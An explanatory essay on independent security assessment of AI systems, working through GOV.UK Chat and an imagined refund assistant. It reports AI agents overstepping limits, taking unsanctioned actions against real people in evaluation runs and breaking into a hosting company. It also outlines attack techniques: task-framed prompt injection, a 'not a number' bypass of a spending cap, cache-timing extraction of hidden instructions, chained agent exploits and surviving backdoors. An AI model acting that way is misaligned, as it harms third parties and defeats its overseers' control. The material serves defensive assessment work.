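# How independent assessors evaluate the security of AI systems they do not operate

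## What is being assessed, and what does security mean for an AI system?

In an outside security assessment, people who neither built a system nor run it judge how well it withstands theft, tampering, takeover and misuse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, financial statements or food supply chains do. Several of them work for organisations that would do the auditing, but the comparison seems fair. Standards bodies have begun to ask for outside testing. Under ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, testing before release is a requirement ("shall"), while the use of independent testers with the right technical skills is a recommendation ("should") for developers and operators.

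### Developer, operator and assessor

The developer trains the model, the operator runs the AI system that contains it, and the assessor judges the security of that system independently of both. Sometimes one company is both developer and operator, as when an AI company sells its own chatbot, but often they are different organisations.

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the British government's mobile app, is a case of the second kind. It answers questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and driving, using the guidance on the government's website. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, sets out who does what. The American company Anthropic developed the language model, Claude Sonnet 4. The Government Digital Service (GDS) operates the chatbot, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts it. To assess the chatbot,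 GDS used the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, and an IT Health Check, a security test common in British government. Amazon is a developer as well as the host, because the search step uses its Titan model. GDS analyses the questions and answers in BigQuery, a Google service.

DSIT's record covers a four-week pilot with at most 2,000 users. GDS has since opened the chatbot to app users generally, with a soft launch on 26 March 2026 and an official launch on 14 May (Hargrove, 2026, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*). The model behind it may have changed since the pilot.

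ETSI uses "developer" more broadly, for anyone who creates or adapts a model or a system, which would make GDS a developer too. The narrower sense is more useful for security because it distinguishes who can answer which question. GDS trained nothing, so it can't tell an assessor much about where Claude's training data came from. Because of this dependence, Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's advanced model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

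### The parts of an AI system

A model is the product of training. An operator turns it into a system by adding an interface, data, filters and a place to run. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) points out that one model can be part of many systems with quite different risks.

A question to GOV.UK Chat passes through most of these parts. Software first scans the question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any. Claude sorts the question by type. A search then finds passages with a similar meaning in an index of roughly 700,000 passages, which GDS made by splitting up about 100,000 government pages. Claude writes an answer from the passages found, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Before the user sees the answer, a language model checks it for tone, quality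 and advice the chatbot should not give.

Each part offers an attacker something different.

| Part | In GOV.UK Chat | What an attacker could want from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers learned in training | Claude Sonnet 4, which GDS reaches through AWS | A copy to run or alter freely |
| Training data | Anthropic's; GDS supplied none | A chance to plant examples that change the model's behaviour, or private text to extract |
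| Instructions, including the "system prompt" that an operator puts before every conversation | Among them, an instruction to rely on government content only | Sight of them, as a guide to the defences, or a way to override them |
| Retrieved data | The 700,000 passages | A place to plant false facts or hidden orders; in other systems, confidential documents |
| Tools | None that act for the user | The power to send, delete, pay or run code with the system's permissions |
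| Filters | Pattern checks on questions, a model's check on answers | A way past them, or a way to make them block honest users |
| Hosting | AWS servers, databases and search index | Stored conversations, passwords, computing power, or an outage |
| Staff | GDS team members with access to the administration system and stored questions | A login, or a person to deceive or bribe |

What most needs protection depends on the system. GOV.UK Chat's source material is public, so nobody gains by stealing it. Users' questions need more protection, because GDS keeps them for 12 months and people asking about benefits or childcare may reveal a good deal about themselves, even though the first filter rejects obvious personal details. Someone who could tamper with the government pages that feed the index might also give thousands of users wrong tax guidance without touching the model.

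### What "secure" means

Security specialists traditionally work with three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information, integrity means that nobody can alter data or behaviour without permission, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. All three apply to AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for NIST, the American standards institute, sorts attacks on generative AI by these properties, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. Its privacy category covers the model's weights, its training data and any documents it can look up. An integrity attack makes the system produce output that serves the attacker's purpose instead of its owner's.

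They then add misuse, a category they describe as specific to generative AI. Here the attacker is a user, perhaps one with a paid account and a valid password, who wants the model to do something its owner has forbidden, such as helping with a crime. An assessor who checked only for intruders would pass the system, because nobody has broken in and the servers are working normally.

The other concern that AI adds is whether a system stays within the authority its operator gave it. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools. It reads its instructions, takes a step, feeds the result back into the model and takes another step. An outsider can hijack an agent by getting hostile text into what it reads, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as a security attack like any other. An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker present. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained and unsanctioned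 action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations.

Whether that second kind of failure is a security matter depends on how security is defined. At an October 2024 workshop, which Ruth Appel reported for the blog Freedom to Tinker, Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne said that AI security protects AI systems from the outside world, while AI safety protects the outside world from AI. Agents don't fit neatly into this distinction, because a hijacked agent has been attacked and can also harm others. Whatever the cause of a failure, an agent's permissions are a good place for an assessor to start, because they limit what the agent can do, such as whether it can send email. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function needs, and to assess the risk of each.

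### Four attacks

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The attack works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. They also use "prompt injection" for cases where a user directly overrides the operator's instructions.

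A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, and it normally comes from the user. DSIT reports that AISI and the IT Health Check testers both found GOV.UK Chat resilient overall, but warned that no one can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips material into the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The effect may stay hidden until a particular word or phrase triggers it. Developers gather text from so many sources that they can hardly vouch for all of it. In October 2025, AISI concluded from work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

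Weight theft means copying the model itself. A thief can then run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it further to remove its refusals. Changing passwords afterwards does not undo the theft, because the thief still has the copy.

### Why a model is not like other software

GOV.UK Chat has two filters, one for questions and one for answers. The question filter uses regular expressions, which are written patterns. For example, the software treats a string as an email address if it has some text, an @ sign, more text, a dot and more text, in that order. An assessor can read the pattern and work out which strings it will catch and which it will miss. The answer filter is a language model, whose behaviour comes from training and is encoded in a vast set of numbers, called weights, that nobody can read as rules. GDS can write down what this filter ought to stop,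 but that does not guarantee that the model will stop it, and the source code that runs the model would be much the same whether it behaved well or badly. Even an assessor with access to the weights (white-box access, as against black-box access to the outputs alone) has to run the model to find out what it does.

Running an AI system once also reveals little about how it will behave. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the program around it usually picks one partly at random, so the system may refuse a question the first time and answer it the second. Operators can often reduce the randomness, which makes the answers to one exact question more consistent. But users can reword the question in countless ways, and consistent answers to one wording are little evidence of how the system will respond to another.

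Learned behaviour also complicates repairs. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and check what else depends on it, but training a model further to fix one fault may change its behaviour elsewhere. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new model and test it again. Changes to the instructions or the surrounding software also matter. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

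Speakers whose views Freedom to Tinker reported differed slightly on how much of AI security is new to security practitioners. Casey Ellis, who founded the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, thought that finding vulnerabilities in AI is very similar to finding them in software. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis for an AI security response team at Carnegie Mellon University, also stressed the similarity but considered AI vulnerabilities more complex, because they can lie in the model or anywhere in the software around it. She attributed about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems to a failure to follow secure development practices. Her figure is an impression rather than a count, but if it is roughly right, an assessor who only tries to trick the model will miss many vulnerabilities that an ordinary software tester would find.

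The old methods are not enough for the other half. Vassilev and colleagues note that scanning a model's files for known vulnerabilities helps with some risks, but that detecting a deliberately poisoned model requires new techniques. They suggest designing applications as if the model were untrusted, so that a bad output can do only limited damage. An assessor can check much of such a design with ordinary methods, since limits on permissions are usually conventional software.

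### Testing, audit, certification and accreditation

People use these words loosely, and a buyer who confuses them may get less assurance than expected. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary for checking things against requirements, provides the standard definitions.

Testing uses a set procedure to determine one or more characteristics of something. For example, an assessor might try 500 times to get past a filter and count the successes. An audit gathers information and evaluates it objectively against requirements specified beforehand. If a company requires two people to approve any copying of model weights, an auditor could check the access records to see whether two people did. Certification is a third party's formal statement that what was assessed meets the requirements. Accreditation is a formal statement that an assessing body, such as a laboratory,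 is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work, and it does not extend to the products the body tests.

A test need not have a pass mark. Only some audits lead to a certificate, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) by CASCO, the ISO committee that maintains this vocabulary. ISO/IEC note that a certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee. ISO's *Conformity assessment* states that ISO does not issue certificates, so a company with a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard on managing information security, for example, got it from a separate body.

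The terms "evaluation" and "verification" are also common in writing on AI. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, system or organisation, and "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training.

The value of an assessment depends heavily on who does it. ISO/IEC call an assessment first-party if the organisation that provides the object carries it out, and second-party if the assessor has a user's interest in the object, as a customer does. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. ISO/IEC's examples of second parties include regulators acting for consumers. A consultant who works under the provider's control is doing first-party work, even if they come from an outside firm.

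The type of test also depends on what is being tested. When GDS attacks GOV.UK Chat to find its weak points, it is running a first-party test of the chatbot. If GDS tried out Claude before choosing it, that would be a second-party test of the model. AISI's work on the chatbot is harder to classify because AISI did not build or run GOV.UK Chat but belongs to DSIT, as GDS does. In an earlier blog post, *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), GDS also described working with "colleagues" at AISI, then the AI Safety Institute, to keep ahead of common attacks, so AISI had advised on the kind of defences it later helped to test. These links do not make the findings wrong, but ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and DSIT's record does not show whether anyone in the shared department could have directed the work.

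In AI, the term "third-party" often has a weaker meaning. Hurel and colleagues apply it to any assessment of an advanced model by an organisation other than the model's developer, and they distinguish this from checks on whether a deployed system complies with its sector's rules. A firm that a developer hires and directs would count as a third party under this definition, though ISO/IEC would class its work with the developer's own.

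## What must an outside assessor know that the operator does not?

An independent assessor starts out knowing less about a system than its operator does. The assessor has to learn much of what the operator knows and add other knowledge, such as how attackers behave elsewhere or what faults a supplier's model may have. An imaginary online shop illustrates the difference. Its assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to $200. Another company trained the assistant's model and runs it on its own servers. The shop's software sends the model each email and carries out the actions that the model requests.

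### What the operator knows best

The shop's staff know what the assistant is for, including which complaints deserve a refund and which ones a person should handle. They also know what a normal day looks like. If the assistant usually issues 40 refunds on a Monday, averaging $35, then 90 refunds averaging $180 would alarm them. An outsider who didn't know the history might see nothing unusual in those figures. The shop also has the logs that anyone would need to reconstruct an incident.

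Staff know some things that are not in any document. Suppose the assistant was slow one busy weekend, and a programmer let it skip the usual checks for emails forwarded from staff addresses so that supervisors could push urgent cases through. The support team still relies on this exemption, but nobody has written it down. A fraudster who got into one employee's mailbox could use it to avoid the checks.

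An assessor can begin to recover this knowledge by asking an engineer to draw the system and follow one email from its arrival to the refund. For each arrow, the assessor asks what data moves, which account the software uses and which company runs the machine at the other end. Interviews work best when the assessor talks to people in several jobs and asks about events instead of rules. "What did you do the last time the assistant got a refund wrong?" is more likely to reveal the weekend workaround than "Do you follow the refund procedure?" The assessor can also sit with the support team for an afternoon, or place an order, complain about it and follow the complaint through the logs.

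The last step is to compare the documents with the live configuration, which may grant permissions that the documents omit. For example, the design document may allow the assistant to read orders and issue refunds, but its account might also be able to change delivery addresses because someone copied the settings from an administrator's account.

Technically strong assessors need these conversations too. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) calls for regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company staff who have the most experience evaluating the model. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works in a developer's offices, can have such discussions daily.

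### What the operator often lacks

The shop knows only about the attacks it notices on its own assistant. Fraudsters can try one method on many companies and keep what works, so a method that is new to the shop may be months old elsewhere. Assessors who test many systems are more likely to have seen it. AISI had tested over 30 advanced models by December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI also ran an exercise with the security company Gray Swan in which attacks on agents exposed 62,000 vulnerabilities across several sectors. That total probably includes many variations on the same tricks, but an operator with one assistant would see very few of them.

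Knowing a better attack method can reverse a test result. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reports tests of two ways to plant an unauthorised request in material that an agent reads. The crude way simply demands the action, while the other presents it as a step the agent must take to finish its user's task. Google's small model gemma-3-12b-it never attempted the action when the request was crude, but attempted it in 57% of trials when the request seemed to be part of the task. An operator that knew only the crude method would have concluded that this model resists prompt injection. The figures are for attempts in a closed test environment, not actual thefts. Someone else also needs to repeat the tests, because Mellafe Zuvic is an independent researcher who uses the results to argue for a defence of his own.

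The same tests covered 27 models. Cheaper models, which companies might choose for large volumes of email, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the developers' flagship models. Some models in both groups did much worse than the rest. The shop may well not know how the model it chose compares with others under attack.

The shop inherits whatever its model learned in training. If someone poisoned the training data so that the model approves any request containing a certain phrase, the shop's logs would look normal until somebody used that phrase. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of language models sold as online services, cites research in which deliberately trained backdoors of this kind survived standard safety training. An outside assessor may not find the backdoor either, but can ask what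 would limit the damage if this model had one.

The shop may not hear about ordinary flaws that others have already found in the model it relies on. A flaw in a model's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, affects every company that uses it. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said at a workshop reported by Freedom to Tinker that it was unclear whom a researcher should tell about such a flaw.

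An outside assessor may not be certain which model it is using. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit in which Gao and colleagues tested nine companies that were selling access to Meta's Llama models in mid-2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could compare each company's outputs with those of the original. The outputs differed at 11 of 31 endpoints (the addresses at which customers reach a model). This does not necessarily mean fraud, because compressing a model to save money can also change its outputs. The figures are old, and the method works only if the tester has the original weights. A customer of a closed model can detect a change by comparing today's outputs with last month's, but cannot confirm what the model was originally.

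Some attacks cross several companies, and no single company sees the whole path. Zhou and colleagues give a hypothetical example that combines separate kinds of attack on an application that looks up web pages and reaches its model through a reseller. An attacker's web page puts instructions into the model's input, and the application then sends its conversation to the attacker. Meanwhile, another customer of the same servers works out the application's hidden instructions from response times. The reseller can also swap in a cheaper model and overcharge.

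The attack on response times is the least obvious. To save work, the company that runs a model may keep the processed beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. An attacker who gets a fast response can infer that someone has recently sent the same opening words, and can guess at them piece by piece. According to Zhou and colleagues, an audit by Gu and colleagues in the second half of 2024 detected this kind of storage at eight of 17 companies that sell access to models, and found that seven of the eight shared it between customers. The shop's own logs would not show that a stranger was measuring response times on the model company's servers.

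Tools can involve more companies. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a paper on what agents disclose when they use tools, notes that a tool's operator is a separate entity with its own data policies and that one request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls. A shop may have read its contract with the model company but never asked what the order-tracking service does with customers' addresses.

The shop's own tests may also fail to support its conclusions. Suppose its programmers sent the assistant 500 hostile emails and none led to a refund. An assessor would ask whether the people who wrote the emails also built the filter, because both might then reflect the same ideas about attackers. The assessor would also ask whether the test used the current model, and whether the programmers counted refunds the model requested or only those that went through. If somebody had disconnected the refund tool to avoid spending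 real money, no email could have produced a refund, and the 500 failed attempts would be no evidence about the live system.

Expert organisations make mistakes of this kind too. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains why agents under test acted against real people and organisations. The agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of 122 runs. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the task, which gave the agent reason to think it could not succeed within the rules. Agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. AISI was the operator in this case, and it intends to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review. This makes sense because AISI, despite its skill at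 testing other people's systems, could not assess its own as an outsider.

### A threat model for the refund assistant

A threat model describes what needs protection, from whom, and what the attacker can do. An assessor should write one before testing, because it determines which tests matter. AISI says it similarly tries to design its own evaluations around specific pathways to harm.

The first task is to list the assets. In *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of AI agents in healthcare, the threat model begins with everything the agent has access to, and then considers what an attacker could use the agent to see or change. The application in that study already had access controls, but its designers had made them for human users, and an agent that draws on several data sources creates paths around them. The shop could easily have the same problem. A support worker may see only the orders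 in cases assigned to them, while the assistant's account can read every order. Its assets include:

- the money available for refunds, and the key that lets the shop's software instruct the payment company;
- customers' names, addresses and purchases;
- the shop's email address, which customers trust and a fraudster could use to deceive them;
- the logs, without which nobody could work out what had happened;
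- the service itself, including the bill for using the model, which an attacker could run up.

The shop would probably have named the money and the customer data unprompted, but it might not have thought of its email address as something to steal.

Zhou and colleagues divide attackers into six classes by the access they have, and these classes fit the shop fairly well.

| Class of attacker | Who it would be here |
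|---|---|
| A user who can only send queries | A customer who tries to talk the assistant into a refund |
| Someone who plants content | A fraudster who hides instructions in an email or attachment |
| Someone who can train the model further | Nobody, provided the shop does not use that service |
| Someone who observes traffic or response times | Another customer on the model company's servers |
| The provider or a go-between | A dishonest employee of the model company or a reseller |
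| A supply-chain attacker | Someone who tampered with training data or a software library |

The first two classes overlap, because a customer's email is both a request and a piece of outside content. An assessor would add the shop's own employees, who have no separate class in the scheme, and then decide which attackers to focus on. With refunds capped at $200, a fraudster with an email account is a much more likely attacker than a spy in a data centre. The tests should also match the attacker's skill. AISI suggests that test prompts should reflect inexperience if the worry is an inexperienced person.

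An entry point is any place where an attacker can put something into the system. The body of an email is the obvious one, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, includes emails among the outside content that a system must treat as hostile. Attachments, subject lines and senders' names are entry points too. The order database is easier to overlook because programmers tend to trust their own database, even when outsiders can write part of it. If customers can type a delivery note at the checkout, and the assistant reads it when it looks up the order, an attacker can plant instructions there weeks before sending an email.

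The assessor then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The shop exchanges data with the model company across one boundary and with the payment company across another. A third lies inside the model's input, between the shop's instructions and the customer's words. Zhou and colleagues observe that current models have nowhere to enforce this boundary.

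The boundary that matters most lies between the model and the shop's tools. Mellafe Zuvic treats the tools and the software that runs them as trusted and the model as untrusted, which may seem odd to a shop that thinks of the model as its own assistant. He distinguishes two checks the software could make here: first, which tools the agent can use at all, and second, whether a particular request, with this amount and this recipient, is allowed. He read the public code of three toolkits for building agents (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and one from the payments company Stripe) and found that all three make the first check by default but not the second. Programmers can add the second check themselves, and later versions may differ. But a shop that says "our assistant can only use approved tools" may be describing only the first check while believing it has both.

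With these pieces in place, the assessor can trace an attack from beginning to end and see who could have supplied each step.

| Step in the attack | What one must know to foresee it | Could the shop supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster places a small order, then emails a complaint with hidden text that presents a refund to another account as part of the procedure | Which ways of wording such text currently work | Probably not, since it sees only attacks on itself |
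| The shop's software combines the email with the shop's instructions and sends both to the model | How the shop builds the model's input | Yes |
| The model follows the hidden text and requests a $180 refund | How often this model obeys such text | Not without tests that use current methods |
| The agent software confirms that the refund tool exists and the request has the right format | What the toolkit checks by default | Only if someone has read its code |
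| The payment company receives a valid request from the shop and pays | What the payment company checks | In part, since another company sets those rules |
| The log records a refund below $200, no alarm sounds and the fraudster repeats the attack | What triggers an alarm | Yes |

The assessment needs the shop's contributions. Without the last row, the assessor could show that one bad refund is possible but not whether fifty, worth $9,950 at $199 each, would go unnoticed. But the shop would have no reason to think that its assistant would request a bad refund at all without the first and third rows.

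"The assistant is secure" is too vague to test. From the attack path, the assessor can write claims that someone could prove wrong:

1. Whatever an email, attachment or delivery note contains, the assistant can refund an order only to the payment method that the customer used for it.
2. Software outside the model blocks any refund that would take the total for an order above $200 or above what the customer paid.
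3. The assistant sends the details of an order only to the email address on that order.
4. If the assistant begins issuing unusual refunds, staff will notice within an hour and can stop it.

The first two claims can hold even if the model obeys every fraudster who writes to it, whether because of a hidden instruction or a backdoor. But they depend on where the software gets its rules. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the rules may come from the model. If the assistant could read a new bank account in an email and add it to the list of approved accounts, a fraudster could get their own account approved by sending an email.

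Details of the code matter too. An early version of ScopeGate, the defence that Mellafe Zuvic built, had a spending limit that one kind of input could bypass. Computers have a special value, "not a number", for the results of impossible sums. This value never counts as greater than 200, so a program that blocks only amounts greater than 200 lets it through. Mellafe Zuvic found the fault with his own collection of 48 hostile inputs. An insider who tests carefully can find such faults, and the assessor of the shop needs to find out whether anybody there did.

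A customer who lies convincingly about a broken lamp could get a refund without making any of the four claims false. The shop may want to reduce this kind of fraud, but it had the same problem when people answered the emails.

### What expertise assessors need in practice

Published requirements for assessors cover knowledge of AI as well as auditing. ISO/IEC 42006 is a standard for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI, and ISO (2025) explains that their auditors need specialised knowledge. iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a summary of the standard, lists competence requirements for both auditors and technical experts with AI knowledge. These requirements concern audits of how a company manages AI, and someone could be very good at such audits without knowing how to hijack a refund assistant.

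The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* come closer to what the shop needs. They call for adversarial testing where it applies and an independent assessment at least once a year by qualified people with AI expertise. The assessors must be independent of the teams that develop and run the system, but not necessarily of the company, so an internal audit department might qualify.

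Work on real products suggests that assessors need more than one kind of expertise. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's team, which combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents, found two software vulnerabilities. The team at first thought that other protections in the product made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

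An assessor may have needed conventional security skills to find those two vulnerabilities and knowledge of prompt injection to recognise that they were harmful. The account comes from OpenAI, and both organisations benefit if the partnership looks productive, but a company has little reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product.

Knowledge of the harm also matters. According to OpenAI, the AISI team that tested its safeguards against biological misuse included people who knew biosecurity as well as people who knew how to attack AI. For the refund assistant, the equivalent would be someone who has investigated payment fraud and knows how criminals turn refunds into cash.

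In 2024 AISI described designing its tests, and even drafting its reports, before it received access to a model, so that time pressure would do less harm to the work. It also thought the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Its lessons from the 2026 incident concern the danger that assessors themselves create. AISI now wants evaluators to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, to watch a test while it runs, and to assume that a capable model may act outside its task. It also checks more carefully that a test can be solved in the intended way. Its update of 1 October 2026 describes its security changes and the work that remains. A careless test of the refund assistant could also cause harm, on a smaller scale, by sending real money to people or hostile emails to customers.

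Outside assessors have blind spots too, some of which come from the research they read. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, 44% were about whether a model behaves as it should, for example under jailbreaks and prompt injection. Only 13% were about whether customers get the service they pay for, whether it stays available at a bounded cost, or whether anyone can trace responsibility afterwards. The real imbalance may be larger, because the review included only a representative selection of the work on behaviour. An assessor who follows the literature closely could spend most of the visit testing hostile emails and never ask what happens if somebody runs up the shop's bill.

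### Can an outsider ever know enough?

Outside assessors usually know a system less well than the people who run it, which raises the concern that their assessments will be shallow. Two weeks of interviews cannot teach an assessor everything that staff learn in two years on the support desk. Victoria Westerhoff, who leads Microsoft's AI red team, told the workshop covered by Freedom to Tinker that understanding a product well helps her team understand its potential harms. Inside knowledge also helped AISI in its work with OpenAI. OpenAI gave AISI non-public tools and details of how its safeguards worked, and AISI found some failures that malicious users without this help would have had much more trouble finding.

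But the conclusion does not follow, because an assessor can add to the operator's knowledge without matching it. OpenAI both developed and operated ChatGPT Agent. Its staff surely knew the product better than anyone at CAISI, yet CAISI found a serious attack that the company had not fixed. The shop, which trained no models and probably employs no specialist in AI security, has more to gain from an outsider than OpenAI had.

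How much the difference in knowledge matters depends on the security question. To learn whether a hostile email can make the assistant request a bad refund, the assessor mainly needs to know about attacks, and could start with only a customer's access. To learn whether this has already happened, they need the shop's logs and someone who can tell a suspicious refund from a generous one. Testing the claim that staff would notice within an hour requires knowing both how fraudsters behave and what staff regard as normal, because a fraudster who knew the shop's habits would keep the refunds small and send the emails on the busiest day. Former employees are harder to assess because they may know about the weekend workaround, and an assessor who has not discovered it will underestimate the threat they pose.

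The objection is strongest against claims that something does not exist. Suppose the shop says its software can reach the payment company only by the route in the engineer's drawing. The assessor can search the code for other routes and ask the payment company which keys it has issued. But if a forgotten test server still holds a working key, skill at prompt injection will not help the assessor find it. Unless the assessor can check the shop's list of systems against an independent record, any conclusion about refunds holds only if that list is complete, and the assessor should state that condition in the assessment.

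## How much access does an assessor need, and how much do assessors get?

The access an assessor needs depends on the claim being tested, both for a large AI developer and for the shop with its refund assistant. A developer may let outsiders query its best model extensively, but this doesn't show them how well it protects the model's weights.

Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an assessor sends inputs and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings. White-box access covers the weights, the architecture (the model's internal design), the training data and the developer's documentation. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early case that assessors need more than inputs and outputs. They treat access to documents, code and internal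 test results as a separate category, which they call "outside-the-box". This distinction is useful because a developer can share the weights but withhold the records, or the reverse.

### What each kind of access can show

A successful attack is good evidence at any level of access. If someone with an ordinary account gets a chatbot to write working malware, its safeguards do not prevent this, whatever the developer claims. Black-box tests also resemble the attacks that most real attackers can carry out.

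Black-box tests are much less informative when the attack fails. When GOV.UK Chat declines a question, an outsider can't always tell whether the pattern filter rejected it, Claude refused it, or the answer check blocked Claude's reply. If Claude complied every time and only the answer check blocked its replies, the chatbot would look well defended, but a single trick that fooled the check would let them all through. Casper and colleagues say the faults of black-box audits include that the auditor cannot study the components separately and that the results can mislead.

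Grey-box access often means seeing a model's logits, the scores from which it calculates a probability for each possible next word. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of refusing a dangerous request. A black-box tester who asks ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals. A tester who can see the logits may notice the 1% chance of compliance on the first try, then reword the request and check whether that chance rises. Some assessors also get a model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. It may reveal that the model has identified a request as a test, but it may also leave out some of what influenced the answer.

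An assessor who has the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output (the gradient) and use this to search for an attack instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes attacks stronger and the search for faults more thorough. The assessor can also train the model further, as someone who stole the weights would. If a day of extra training removes the model's refusals, they won't protect anyone once the weights are stolen.

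But white-box access can't show whether somebody could steal the weights. The weights are the same whether the developer stores them in a locked facility or on a laptop. To judge how well they are protected, an assessor needs records, such as access logs and lists of accounts, and staff who can explain them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it received non-public evidence of this kind through existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The existing documents have one advantage over the answers because nobody wrote them for METR. None of these sources can show how a model will respond to an attack that nobody has tried.

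| Security claim | Access that can test it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A published jailbreak no longer works on the chatbot | Black box | Whether a reworded version works |
| The model refuses even without its filters | Queries to the unfiltered model, which the developer must arrange | Whether stronger attacks would succeed |
| A thief could not quickly train away the refusals | White box, or permission to train a copy on the developer's machines | Whether a more skilled thief could |
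| Nobody outside the company has copied the weights | Access logs, network records and staff | Whether the records are complete |
| Monitoring covers every agent the company uses | Code, a list of the agents and staff | Whether the list is complete |

An assessor also needs access early enough. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but outsiders have often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late for some risks. A developer uses its models internally long before it sells them, and many risks depend as much on the procedures and monitoring around a model as on the model itself. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into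 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo wants to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute.

### Four levels of assurance

An assessor with less access has to take more of the developer's claims on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole company, including its internal processes.

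Suppose a developer says that nobody can copy its weights without two people's approval. The levels apply to whole audits, but one claim is enough to illustrate them:

- At level 1, an auditor might test the approval system that the company presents, and accept the company's account of where it keeps the weights.
- At level 2, the auditor would see more non-public information, such as the access records, and would ask whether the rule also covers backups and researchers' copies. They would still have to assume that the records are genuine.
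- At level 3, the auditor would need to check many of the remaining assumptions, perhaps by comparing the records with evidence from the hardware.
- At level 4, the auditor would have to rule out any deception that mattered, even by a company that had prepared a false set of records.

Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice, so most assessments in January 2026 fell below it. Most used only public information and products. Developers that gave assessors more usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

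Some assessments in early 2026 went further. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company instead of one model at a time, which is a feature of level 2. But the companies supplied much of the evidence, and METR could publish non-public information only with their approval.

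Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now, for both technical and organisational reasons. One difficulty is that the company controls almost everything the auditor sees. To prove that no copy of the weights ever left the company, an auditor would need a complete list of the machines that had held one, which the company itself would normally supply. The auditor would need evidence the company could not alter, and enough qualified people to examine it. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research on these problems, and the leading developers to run early trials.

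### How to give access without new leaks

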